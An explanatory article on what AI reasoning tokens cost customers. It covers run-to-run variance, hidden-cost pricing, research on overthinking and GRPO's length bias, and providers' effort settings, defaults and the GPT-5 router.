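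For coding agents, reasoning may be a fairly small part of the bill. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found that output, which includes reasoning, made up 11.0% of spending in the coding sessions it analyzed. Rereading earlier context made up 58.6%, even at about a tenth of the normal input price, and new input made up the rest. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* also finds that input drives the cost of coding agents. Some of the reread context may be old reasoning, since several providers keep it in the conversation. Even so, overlong reasoning probably matters less to a customer who runs long coding sessions than to one who sends single hard questions.

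### One query, six bills

The cost of a query also varies when the same model answers it again. Chen and colleagues gave 60 competition mathematics problems to three models six times each, with identical prompts:

| Model | Average variation | Largest ratio between the longest and shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.38 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 2.0 |

The middle column gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the reasoning token counts divided by their average. It averaged 0.29 across the models reported in the study. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 Mini used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run as on another run of the same problem.

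This randomness limits how accurate a forecast can be. Even a forecaster who knew the true average for every query would typically miss the reasoning token count of a single run by about 29%. Practical forecasts do worse because they must also estimate the average. Chen and colleagues predicted the cost of a query from the five most similar earlier queries. Their predictions were off by $0.031 on average, compared with $0.040 for guessing each model's average cost. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the predictions explained almost none of the variation in cost. The researchers therefore suggest forecasting a range of costs instead of a single figure.

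They call the variation irreducible, which may be slightly too strong. They made the five repeat runs on different days from the original, so changes by the providers may have contributed to it.

A monthly bill is easier to forecast than the cost of a single query, because long and short runs partly cancel out. If runs vary independently by 29%, the random error in the total for 100 similar queries is about 29% / √100, or 3%. But a few very long runs can make the total harder to predict. In Moon's test, one of 30 calls to Claude Fable 5 cost $1.99, or 31% of the total. Agents can vary even more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that runs of the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens. Variation on this scale also makes it hard for an outside auditor to tell an inflated token count from a long run.

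Even two requests that should be equivalent may differ in cost. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 on each of the 30 problems five times with effort set to high and five times with effort unset. Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default. The calls with effort set to high cost $0.080 on average and the others $0.070, with a 95% confidence interval of $0.002 to $0.020 for the difference. Accuracy was almost the same, with 139 and 137 correct answers out of 150, respectively.

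The experiment doesn't explain the difference. The median costs were nearly equal, at $0.042 and $0.041, so most of the gap came from a minority of expensive runs. With only 30 distinct problems, the gap could be due to chance. It could also be due to the order of the calls, since the request with the explicit setting always entered the queue first, or to some undocumented difference in how Anthropic handles the two requests.

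### Competing on the price that buyers see

If customers choose by list price and pay for total usage, providers have a reason to keep the list price low and pay less attention to usage. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) analyzes this situation in other markets, where sellers can hide the cost of add-ons such as printer ink. It shows that sellers can keep hiding these costs despite competition if some buyers don't think about the add-on at all. Otherwise, we would expect competition to expose the costs, because a seller with low ones gains by publicizing them and buyers who notice missing information will assume the worst.

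Suppose a bank account costs $100 to provide, and banks also charge $20 in hidden fees at no extra cost to themselves. Half the customers don't foresee the fees and pay them. The other half take precautions to avoid them, which is as burdensome to them as paying $5. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $90, because the fees bring in an average of $10 per customer. Unaware customers then pay $110, while aware customers pay $90, or the equivalent of $95 with the burden of the precautions included.

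If a rival exposes the fees and offers a $100 account with nothing hidden, aware customers stay where they are, because $95 is better than $100. Unaware customers who hear the rival's message learn to avoid the fees, so they also prefer the $90 account. The rival has paid to educate people and gained no business, so no bank has a reason to expose the fees.

In the market for AI models, the token price is like the advertised price, and the length of the reasoning is like the hidden fee. Customers who know about the hidden fee can protect themselves by lowering the effort setting or testing which model finishes their tasks most cheaply, while others see only a low price per million tokens.

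The comparison with a bank's penalty fee is imperfect, because reasoning costs the provider money to generate and may improve the answer. API customers also receive a token count after each call and can learn from it. The price reversals don't prove that any provider set out to exploit inattentive customers, since a smaller, cheaper model may need more steps to solve the same problem.

Providers do compete hard on the visible price. Woolf lists a series of price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic between July and September 2026, starting with an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, and argues that the two companies were partly reacting to each other. He also cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many models, showing that the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level. Total spending on Vercel's service rose over the same period, which Woolf attributes to models improving faster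 than their prices are falling. Longer reasoning would also raise spending, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Advertising the cost of a task

Shrouding works only while sellers keep quiet about the hidden part of the cost, and some AI companies now advertise it. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it published a chart of model quality against cost per task. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart. Axios reported that OpenAI promoted the new prices as more intelligence per dollar, at a time when customers seemed much more interested in price.

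Companies also advertise that their models use fewer tokens. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5 as scoring higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task determines how companies price their models. The investor Tunguz describes a price reversal that became a selling point. Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67% more per token than Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet model but used 76% fewer tokens to reach the same result. A task that cost $1 on Sonnet therefore cost about $0.40 on Opus (1.67 × 0.24 × $1).

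These examples are evidence against a simple shrouding story, in which no seller gains by telling customers about the hidden cost. A provider with an efficient model gains by disclosing it if enough customers can switch, and Woolf notes that switching models often takes only a toggle in a coding tool. But providers choose which comparisons to publish, and a company whose model reasons at length has no similar reason to publish its cost per task, so independent measurements matter more for that model.

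Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compares how many tokens models use for reasoning relative to the solution, which the usual charts of quality against token price leave out. Other researchers calculate the cost per correct answer by dividing the total bill by the number of correct answers, so the figure includes the cost of failed attempts. In Moon's test it was $0.025 for GPT-5.6 Terra, $0.077 for Claude Sonnet 5 with no effort setting, and $0.216 for Claude Fable 5, which solved all 30 problems. Calculating these figures requires only the bill and the answers, not the reasoning trace, but they don't show how much of the reasoning a model needed to get its answers right.

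A published cost per task is also less useful the less the tasks resemble the customer's own. In the March data from Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $9.45 on competition mathematics and GPT-5.2 cost $6.19, but on short factual questions Opus was cheaper, at $41.20 compared with $68.70. A customer with mixed work would have to test a sample of it on both models, and repeat the test whenever a provider changes a model or its default settings.

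## How much of the reasoning is wasted

A usage record shows how many reasoning tokens a model generated but not how many it needed. Researchers have tried to measure the gap, mostly with open-weight models, whose full reasoning traces they can read and cut short at any point. They call the excess "overthinking", a term that covers two claims. The first is that a model keeps reasoning after its answer has stopped improving, which adds cost. The second is that the extra reasoning makes the answer worse.

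### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the price study, asked an early open-weight reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview what 2 plus 3 is. It used 901 tokens and solved the problem 13 times, although it had the answer after 39. The researchers turned this into a measure:

outcome efficiency = tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens

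For 2 + 3, the result is 39 / 901, or 4.3%. On three sets of school and competition mathematics problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 42% and 52%. When a response contained the right answer, the first attempt was correct more than 92% of the time. The models also made more attempts at easy problems than at hard ones.

This measure is too strict because it counts every check after the first correct answer as waste. Checking a correct answer is still useful because, before checking, it isn't clear that the first answer is right. In up to 8% of these cases, a later attempt gave the right answer after the first had missed it. Whether that is worth half the tokens depends on how serious a mistake would be for the customer.

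### Lost money and lost answers

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) separates verbose from harmful overthinking by cutting a trace after each step and making the model answer immediately from what it has written so far. Any reasoning after the first step at which the model answers correctly is verbose overthinking if its final answer is also correct, and harmful overthinking if its final answer is wrong. In the verbose case, the customer paid more for the same result.

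In a test of five open models on questions about diagrams, charts and other images, average accuracy would have been almost 10 points higher if each model had stopped at its first correct answer. Existing methods for ending the reasoning early cut verbose overthinking by as much as half, but did little about harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it.

Stopping at the first correct answer requires already knowing the answer, so the 10 points can't be gained in practice. A model that often changes its answer may also reach the right one by luck, especially when it chooses among four options. Caldarella and colleagues found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), which suggests that luck isn't the main explanation, though the free-form questions may also have been harder.

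In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on 963 questions. They cut each reasoning trace about every 256 tokens and asked the model for 16 answers at each cut to reduce the effect of chance. For each trace, they found the earliest point at which accuracy was highest, then measured how much reasoning came after it and how much accuracy had fallen by the end.

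| Benchmark | Reasoning after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| **Average** | **64.3%** | **9.0 points** |

The models did not always lose more answers where they wasted a larger share of their tokens. They wasted the largest share on MATH500 but lost hardly any answers there, far fewer than on GPQA, where they wasted a smaller share. A customer therefore can't infer from a long trace that the answer is worse.

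The 9 points probably include some noise. If the model's true accuracy were 50% at every stopping point in a trace, an estimate from sixteen answers would typically be off by 12.5 points, and the best of 32 such estimates would be around 75%. The method would then show a loss of about 25 points even though the extra reasoning had done no harm. The model probably settles on one answer well before the end of most traces, which makes the estimates steadier, but picking the peak in hindsight still exaggerates the later drop in accuracy.

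### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

A more direct test is to have a model reason for longer and see whether it makes more mistakes. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* with nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, all since superseded. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always two.

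The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they told the model how much to reason. In the natural setup, they let it answer each question five times and sorted the answers by length. When the distraction was statistics, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% accuracy to between 85% and 90% in both setups. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the natural setup.

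In the natural setup, an answer may be long because the model had already gone wrong, which probably makes it write more before it stops. The controlled setup largely avoids this problem, so the result for Opus is better evidence than the much larger drop for DeepSeek-R1 that length itself does harm.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few solved examples in the prompt corrected this.

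Gema and colleagues built these tasks to provoke failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 even improved with more reasoning when the distraction was computer code and the researchers controlled the reasoning length. Longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but these tests don't measure how often it does in ordinary use.

Models also waste reasoning on questions they can't answer. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), Gemma-4-12B used an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens on Arabic questions about facts it didn't know and 561 on questions about facts it did. GPT-OSS-120B also roughly doubled its reasoning, while Qwen3.6 showed no difference. Between 79% and 93% of the reasoning tokens in the experiment came before a wrong answer, partly because most of the questions were about facts the models didn't know. Still, a customer who asks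 for an obscure date may well pay more for a wrong answer than for a right one.

### The price of one more correct answer

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, compared 33 models on easy and hard questions. A typical easy one asks for the length in centimeters of a steel rod one meter long. The hard ones include logic puzzles, algorithms and competition mathematics. Several of the models can run with reasoning on or off, which makes it possible to work out what each additional correct answer costs:

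tokens per extra correct answer = extra tokens per question / increase in the share of correct answers

With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B used an average of 1,632 reasoning tokens per easy question, and its accuracy rose from 96.9% to 98.3%. Each additional correct answer therefore took 1,632 / 0.014, or about 117,000 tokens. On the hard questions, it used 10,556 more tokens than with reasoning off, but accuracy rose from 18.9% to 55.5%, so each additional correct answer took about 29,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the rate for GPT-6.2 Sol, each additional correct answer would cost $1.17 on the easy questions and $0.29 on the hard ones.

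| Model | Tokens per extra correct answer, easy questions | Tokens per extra correct answer, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72,000 | 35,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 117,000 | 29,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37,000 | 45,000 |

In the other rows, Claude Sonnet 4 and the smallest Qwen model surprisingly gained slightly more accuracy per token from reasoning on easy questions than on hard ones. Sonnet used only 706 tokens on an easy question, and the small Qwen model had more mistakes to correct. The figures for easy questions are rough because they depend on gains of 1.4 to 4.8 points.

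The choice of questions also affects the result. Aggarwal and colleagues kept an easy question only if a model without a reasoning phase answered it correctly all eight times, and kept hard tasks only if a small reasoning model clearly beat a large non-reasoning one. The benchmark is a good test of whether a model adjusts its effort to the question, but it can't measure how much of a normal customer's bill is waste.

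Turning reasoning on is only the first step, and the price of a further improvement rises as reasoning grows. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, ran the open-weight model Kimi-K3 on the same agent tasks at four effort settings:

| Change in effort | Change in tokens | Success rate | Tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none to low | −1.48 million | slightly higher | none, since usage fell |
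| low to high | +0.99 million | 69.7% to 78.4% | 114,000 |
| high to max | +0.80 million | no measurable gain | no finite price |

The agent used fewer tokens overall with a little reasoning than with none, because without reasoning it wrote much more in its replies and tool calls. Going from low to high reasoning then raised its score by 8.7 points. Going from high to max used another 0.80 million tokens with no gain. A customer who tested only low and max would miss this, because they would see an average of about 206,000 tokens per point and might consider it acceptable.

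*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy at 32 token budgets. Such fine measurements would be useful, but these are weak evidence because the numbers are inconsistent. The paper reports that the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. The curve has a plausible shape, but with one run per problem, 28.2% would be 16.9 problems, which is not a whole number. The paper also counts 79 answers that turned from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and 24 that turned from wrong to right, a net loss of 55, while the reported drop in accuracy is equivalent to less than one answer.

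### What an agent could leave out

Higher effort can fail to improve results even when the extra text isn't redundant. Zeng and colleagues had an AI judge read agents' work records and mark anything the agents could have left out, such as repeated plans, second readings of an unchanged file, and approaches that led nowhere. Across six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the judge marked about 18% of the output as waste. Kimi-K3 generated 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at maximum effort as at low effort, and the judge still rated 66% of the maximum-effort reasoning as useful.

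The researchers then tested the judge. While Kimi-K3 worked, they deleted restated and padded passages from its reasoning before it chose its next action.

| Reasoning deleted | Software tasks solved | Tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| restated and padded passages (41% and 46%) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| all | 73.0% | 56.0% |

So more than two fifths of the reasoning could be removed with little or no loss of accuracy, while removing all of it lowered accuracy by 16 points on the software tasks and 9 on the tool-use tasks. This is stronger evidence than a peak picked in hindsight, because the judge saw only the work so far. However, it comes only from Kimi-K3, the one model of the six with a complete visible trace. For the others, Zeng and colleagues could judge the visible replies and tool calls but not the full reasoning that customers had paid for.

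There is also good evidence that models can reason too little. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes how QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 dropped promising approaches to hard mathematics problems too early, and switched approaches more often when their final answers were wrong. Such a trace is long, but the model needed to pursue one approach further, so capping the trace's length could make the problem worse.

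Better models can also use fewer reasoning tokens. GPT-OSS-120B answered 57.9% of the hard questions in Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark with an average of 4,968 tokens, while the older Qwen3-235B answered 55.5% with an average of 12,057. On the easy questions, GPT-OSS used 154 reasoning tokens and Qwen used 1,632, and their accuracy differed by about one point. Companies that now advertise lower token use are therefore describing a real improvement, and the comparison suggests that better training could have avoided much of Qwen's reasoning.

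### Why training makes models long-winded

Developers teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and adjusts itself according to the rewards it gets. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used for R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward *R*, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each answer with its group:

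advantage = (*R* − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. But GRPO also divides by the length of the answer, so each token gets only its share of the advantage. Here is an invented group of four answers, two of them correct:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
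| correct, short | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| correct, long | 10,000 | +1 | +0.0001 |
| wrong, short | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| wrong, long | 10,000 | −1 | −0.0001 |

The long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so training favors longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and argued that it may partly explain why answers grew longer during DeepSeek's training, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their modified method, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. It stopped wrong answers from getting longer and kept the gains in reasoning. They also found the division by length in popular open-source code for PPO, an older method.

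Papers disagree about how much this bias matters. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than models trained only on correct ones, which supports the explanation. But according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the two directions roughly cancel out in GRPO, and the bias is more serious in a related method called GSPO. Overall, answers tend to shrink if the model gets most of its training questions right and grow if it gets most of them wrong.

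Even without the division by length, GRPO rewards an answer as a whole. If a model finds the solution and then checks it four times, the checks earn the same credit as the solution. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model and found that its successful answers repeated their conclusion more often than its failed answers to the same question. Training could therefore reinforce the repetition along with the success. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in a single simulated training step on Qwen3-8B, where GRPO favored responses that resembled the model's thinking mode although only the final answer earned a reward.

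The habit also spreads to questions that don't need it. If every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so GRPO gives no direct signal to change the model. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that answers to such questions still grew longer during training. It proposes that the model learns from hard questions to use phrases that open a new line of reasoning, then uses them everywhere. This would explain the 1,632 tokens on questions like the one about the steel rod.

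### Shortening the reasoning

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. *Know When to Stop* (2026) objects that a length penalty discourages necessary reasoning as much as waste. Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark results support this. Across six combinations of shortening method and model, token use on easy questions fell by 12% to 91%, but accuracy on hard questions also fell in five of the six. L1, which rewards the model for controlling its length, cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning on easy questions by 45% but lowered its accuracy on hard ones by 13.1 points. AdaptThink was the exception, using 82% fewer tokens on easy questions and scoring 1.8 points higher on hard ones, although it saved only 37% of tokens outside mathematics.

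More selective methods try to remove only what follows the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues had QwQ write ten answers to each training problem and trained it to prefer trimmed versions of the correct ones. It then used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 with the same accuracy. Wei and colleagues cut successful answers soon after the solution appears, check that the shorter version still gives the right result, and reward it above the original. This shortened the reasoning in mathematics, science and programming while largely preserving performance. (Shorter traces may be harder for people to follow, which is a separate cost.)

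Customers can reduce the waste a little themselves by changing their prompts. When Aggarwal and colleagues told the Qwen3 models not to overthink, token use fell by 23% on easy questions with no change in accuracy, and by 6% on hard questions, where accuracy dropped by 1.1 points.

Guan and colleagues calculated that stopping each reasoning trace at the perfect point could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2% of the token budget. If the only choice were whether to reason about a question at all, perfect decisions would still need 71.4%. The practical methods they tested did worse, as expected, because these limits assume that the right answers are already known.

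### Whether billing is to blame

Nearly all the detailed evidence of overthinking comes from open-weight models, whose reasoning traces anyone can read. The builders of these models may earn nothing when another company runs them, and that company's customers can see the padding. Overthinking can therefore occur without hidden reasoning or per-token billing. Ordinary training methods produce it, and GRPO's formula has no price term.

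In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, the closed models used fewer reasoning tokens than most of the open ones. OpenAI's o3 used an average of 235 reasoning tokens per easy question and Claude Sonnet 4 used 706, while most open reasoning models used more than 1,300. If hidden billing were the main cause of waste, we would expect the closed models to use more.

This doesn't rule out billing as a cause. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models but also sell access to them by the token, so they aren't a clean comparison group. A company can also profit from waste that it did nothing to create. A provider that wanted to create waste might reward length in training, or choose longer reasoning that it knows doesn't help. None of these studies found either practice, though they couldn't examine how closed models were trained. A provider with little motive to remove waste would only have to leave a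 known problem alone while its researchers work on something else.

A provider's motive to cut wasted reasoning may be weak. The request priced earlier at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, costs the customer $0.132. If OpenAI could remove 40% of the reasoning, about the share that Zeng and colleagues deleted from Kimi-K3's, without changing the answer, the customer would pay $0.084. OpenAI would then need 57% more requests to earn the same revenue from output. It would find them at once if customers were waiting for capacity. If it had idle chips, it would have paid for research that reduces its own income, unless the lower bill attracted enough new business.

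If the weak-motive explanation is right, providers should shorten reasoning fastest where they bear its cost, in subscriptions and when chips are scarce, and more slowly for customers who pay by the token and rarely compare total bills. The simple accusation of padding does not imply this difference. Testing for it would require token counts for the same model under both kinds of plan. Knowing how much of each count was redundant would also help, but only the provider can run the deletion test on a hidden trace.

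## Effort settings and who chooses the default

The effort setting is the one direct way for customers who pay for hidden reasoning to influence how much of it they get. Providers choose the default, and few people seem to change it. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, and most users kept the lower setting even after Anthropic added several reminders that they could raise it.

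### What each control guarantees

An effort setting influences how much a model reasons but doesn't fix the amount. OpenAI writes that it "guides the model" on how much to think, and Anthropic calls it soft guidance. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as relative guidelines rather than strict token guarantees. Customers can combine the setting with numeric controls, only some of which are binding.

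| Control | What the customer sets | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | a level, such as low or high | no particular number of tokens |
| Token budget | a number of tokens to aim for | nothing firm, since the model may overshoot |
| Output limit | a maximum number of tokens per request | the model stops there, perhaps before answering |
| Spending cap | a dollar amount per session | the provider pauses the work when the cost reaches it |

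The Gemini customer whose low-effort request for a web address used 63,853 reasoning tokens couldn't claim that Google had broken a promise, because Google had never given a number for "low".

Google let Gemini 2.5 Pro customers set a reasoning budget between 128 and 32,768 tokens, but warned that the model might overshoot or undershoot it. For Gemini 3 models, Google recommends named levels instead. *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni* (Batra, 2026) lists this switch among the changes that developers would notice.

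Anthropic offers no separate reasoning budget on its current models, but it does offer a budget for a whole agent task. The model receives a running count of the tokens it has left and tries to finish before they run out. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of a security review with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The agent makes three requests, which use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens, so 81,000 remain. The count includes reasoning, tool results and the final report. Each piece of text counts only once, even if the customer pays for it again on later requests, so the budget doesn't track the bill. The model may exceed the budget to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt.

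An output limit stops a model from exceeding it but doesn't make the model plan for a shorter answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the limit as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how much reasoning the model allocates, and recommends lowering the thinking level instead to save money. The limit also applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes 50 requests can use up to 50 times the limit.

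A dollar cap is more useful for agents that work unattended. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) introduces one that Anthropic enforces on each session of its hosted agents, and warns that without a cap "you find out from the invoice." In March 2026, Google added spending caps for whole projects. These caps limit the customer's loss but don't show whether the money was spent on useful reasoning.

Intermediaries can change what an effort level means. OpenRouter resells many companies' models through a single interface, and some of those models accept a token budget but no effort level. For these models, OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* lists high effort as 80% of the output limit, medium as 50% and low as 20%. With a limit of 25,000 tokens, medium effort allows 12,500 tokens of reasoning. A customer who doubles the limit to avoid truncated answers also doubles the reasoning allowance, perhaps without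 meaning to.

### The levels on offer

| Provider | Levels | Default | Can customers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | up to seven, from none to max | medium on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | on GPT-5.5, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or the GPT-6.2 models |
| Anthropic | five on recent models, from low to max | high on most models, medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | on Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, but not on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 |
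| Google | up to four, from minimal to high | medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash, high on Gemini 3.1 Pro | not completely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash or Flash-Lite |

(Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, whose settings may differ.)

The lowest available setting is higher on several newer models. Claude Opus 5 let customers disable reasoning at high effort and below, but Opus 5.5 doesn't allow this at any effort level. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the minimal level, but 3.7 and 3.8 Flash return an error. Customers of the newer models have lost the only setting with a predictable reasoning token count, zero. The loss may matter little, since a model at low effort can still answer some questions without reasoning.

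At every effort level, all three companies let their models adjust how much they reason, using fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on hard ones. Anthropic states that no level, not even max, guarantees any reasoning on a particular request. This is a sensible design, given how many tokens models can waste on easy questions. But a customer who asks for high effort and gets a small reasoning count can't tell whether the question was easy or the model stopped reasoning too soon.

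Effort levels with the same name aren't equivalent across models. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, medium effort on Claude Sonnet 5 is comparable to high effort on the older Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet 5.5 is calibrated differently from both. Besides reasoning, the setting affects how many files the model reads, which tools it uses, and how many steps it takes before checking in with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). In a long coding session, where rereading earlier text makes up most of the bill, fewer steps could save more than shorter reasoning.

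Anthropic describes the effort levels in words rather than figures, promising, for example, "significant token savings with some capability reduction" at low effort. The most useful measurements are still Zeng and colleagues' tests of Kimi-K3, which improved between low and high effort but not between high and max. Anthropic similarly tells customers that high effort provides most of the gain in Claude Fable 5.2 and that max often adds only a little.

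Anthropic recommends that customers test several effort levels on their own tasks. A company with a set of graded examples can do this in an afternoon, but most subscribers don't have one.

On Anthropic's models, changing the effort level mid-conversation can also cost money because it can invalidate the stored copy of the earlier text. In Anthropic's demonstration, switching from medium to low meant that 3,546 tokens had to be stored again instead of reread. At the storage and rereading prices given earlier, the switch adds the equivalent of about 4,080 input tokens. With 100,000 stored tokens, it would add 115,000. Some newer models allow the level to be changed for a single message without this charge.

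### Lower defaults for customers who pay by the token

All three companies have lowered a default effort setting for customers who pay by the token, even though a provider that earns a margin on each reasoning token should prefer a high default.

According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning. OpenAI returned to medium with GPT-5.5. Google lowered its default from high in Gemini 3 Flash to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash, explaining that medium was faster and gave very good results on a wide range of tasks. Anthropic made the same change between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

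These changes are evidence against the idea that providers set defaults to sell as many tokens as possible. They don't rule it out, because a newer model might generate more tokens at medium effort than its predecessor did at high. Lower defaults also make sense for a provider that has more customers than its chips can serve, or that wants to do well in comparisons of cost per task.

Anthropic's recommendations have differed from its defaults in both directions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it recommends medium effort for most applications, but the default is high. A customer who keeps the default therefore pays for more reasoning than Anthropic thinks most applications need. For Opus 4.7, it recommends starting coding work at the extra-high level, one step above the default. A cautious choice of one default for many different uses would explain both cases, while deliberate padding would explain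 only the Sonnet case.

A default can change without the customer doing anything. Google lets developers request "gemini-flash-latest", a name that always points to a recent Flash model. Google pointed it to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. Programs that used this name without setting an effort level dropped from high to medium effort that day. Their owners would have seen the model, price and amount of reasoning change at once, which makes it hard to work out what caused any change in quality.

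### When the provider pays for each token

On a flat-rate plan, extra tokens only add to the provider's costs, so the provider has an incentive to cut reasoning. For example, a hypothetical subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages that each use 3,000 reasoning tokens, for a total of 1.8 million. If those tokens cost the provider $5 per million, the reasoning would cost $9 and the provider would keep $11 before other expenses.

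| | Full reasoning | Half the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's profit from the $20 plan | $11.00 | $15.50 |
| Provider's profit if the same tokens sell at $10 per million | $9.00 | $4.50 |

Halving the reasoning raises the profit on each subscription from $11 to $15.50 and lowers the profit on token sales by the same $4.50. The provider would earn less from subscriptions after the cut only if more than 29% of subscribers left, and they would have to notice the decline before leaving because of it.

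Usage limits complicate this. If a plan's allowance depends on tokens and a heavy user uses it up every month, halving the length of the model's reasoning gives that user more messages and hardly changes the provider's costs. The provider saves money on light users, who never reach the limit and would use fewer tokens. So a lower default can benefit heavy users even if the provider chose it to save money.

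### GPT-5 and the automatic router

OpenAI went further than changing a default when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a router that sent each ChatGPT message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Until then, ChatGPT's paying users had picked a model from a menu, and most didn't pick one that reasoned.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said the router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this." OpenAI planned to keep training the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. These signals are reasonable, but they favor answers that users like, and users may well like a fluent answer that needed more thought.

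The launch went badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the router had been out of service for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Users also objected to losing the older models, especially GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon brought back for paying subscribers.

On August 12, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. It also let subscribers to the $20 Plus plan manually select the reasoning model for up to 3,000 messages a week, up from 200 at launch. These changes let subscribers who distrusted the router avoid it for nearly everything they did.

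The old menu had left most people with no reasoning, and the router gave some to people who had never asked for it. According to Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7% after the launch, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. These figures count users, so they don't show how much reasoning each one got, or how often the router withheld it from a message that needed it.

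In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, to a reasoning model. They now got the fast model unless they chose reasoning. The change is consistent with a cost motive, since these users bring in the least money per message, and also with a preference for quick replies in casual chat.

A router makes underprovision harder to detect than a low default does. Users can look up a default, which is the same for every message, but a router chooses separately for each one, and an occasional wrong choice looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

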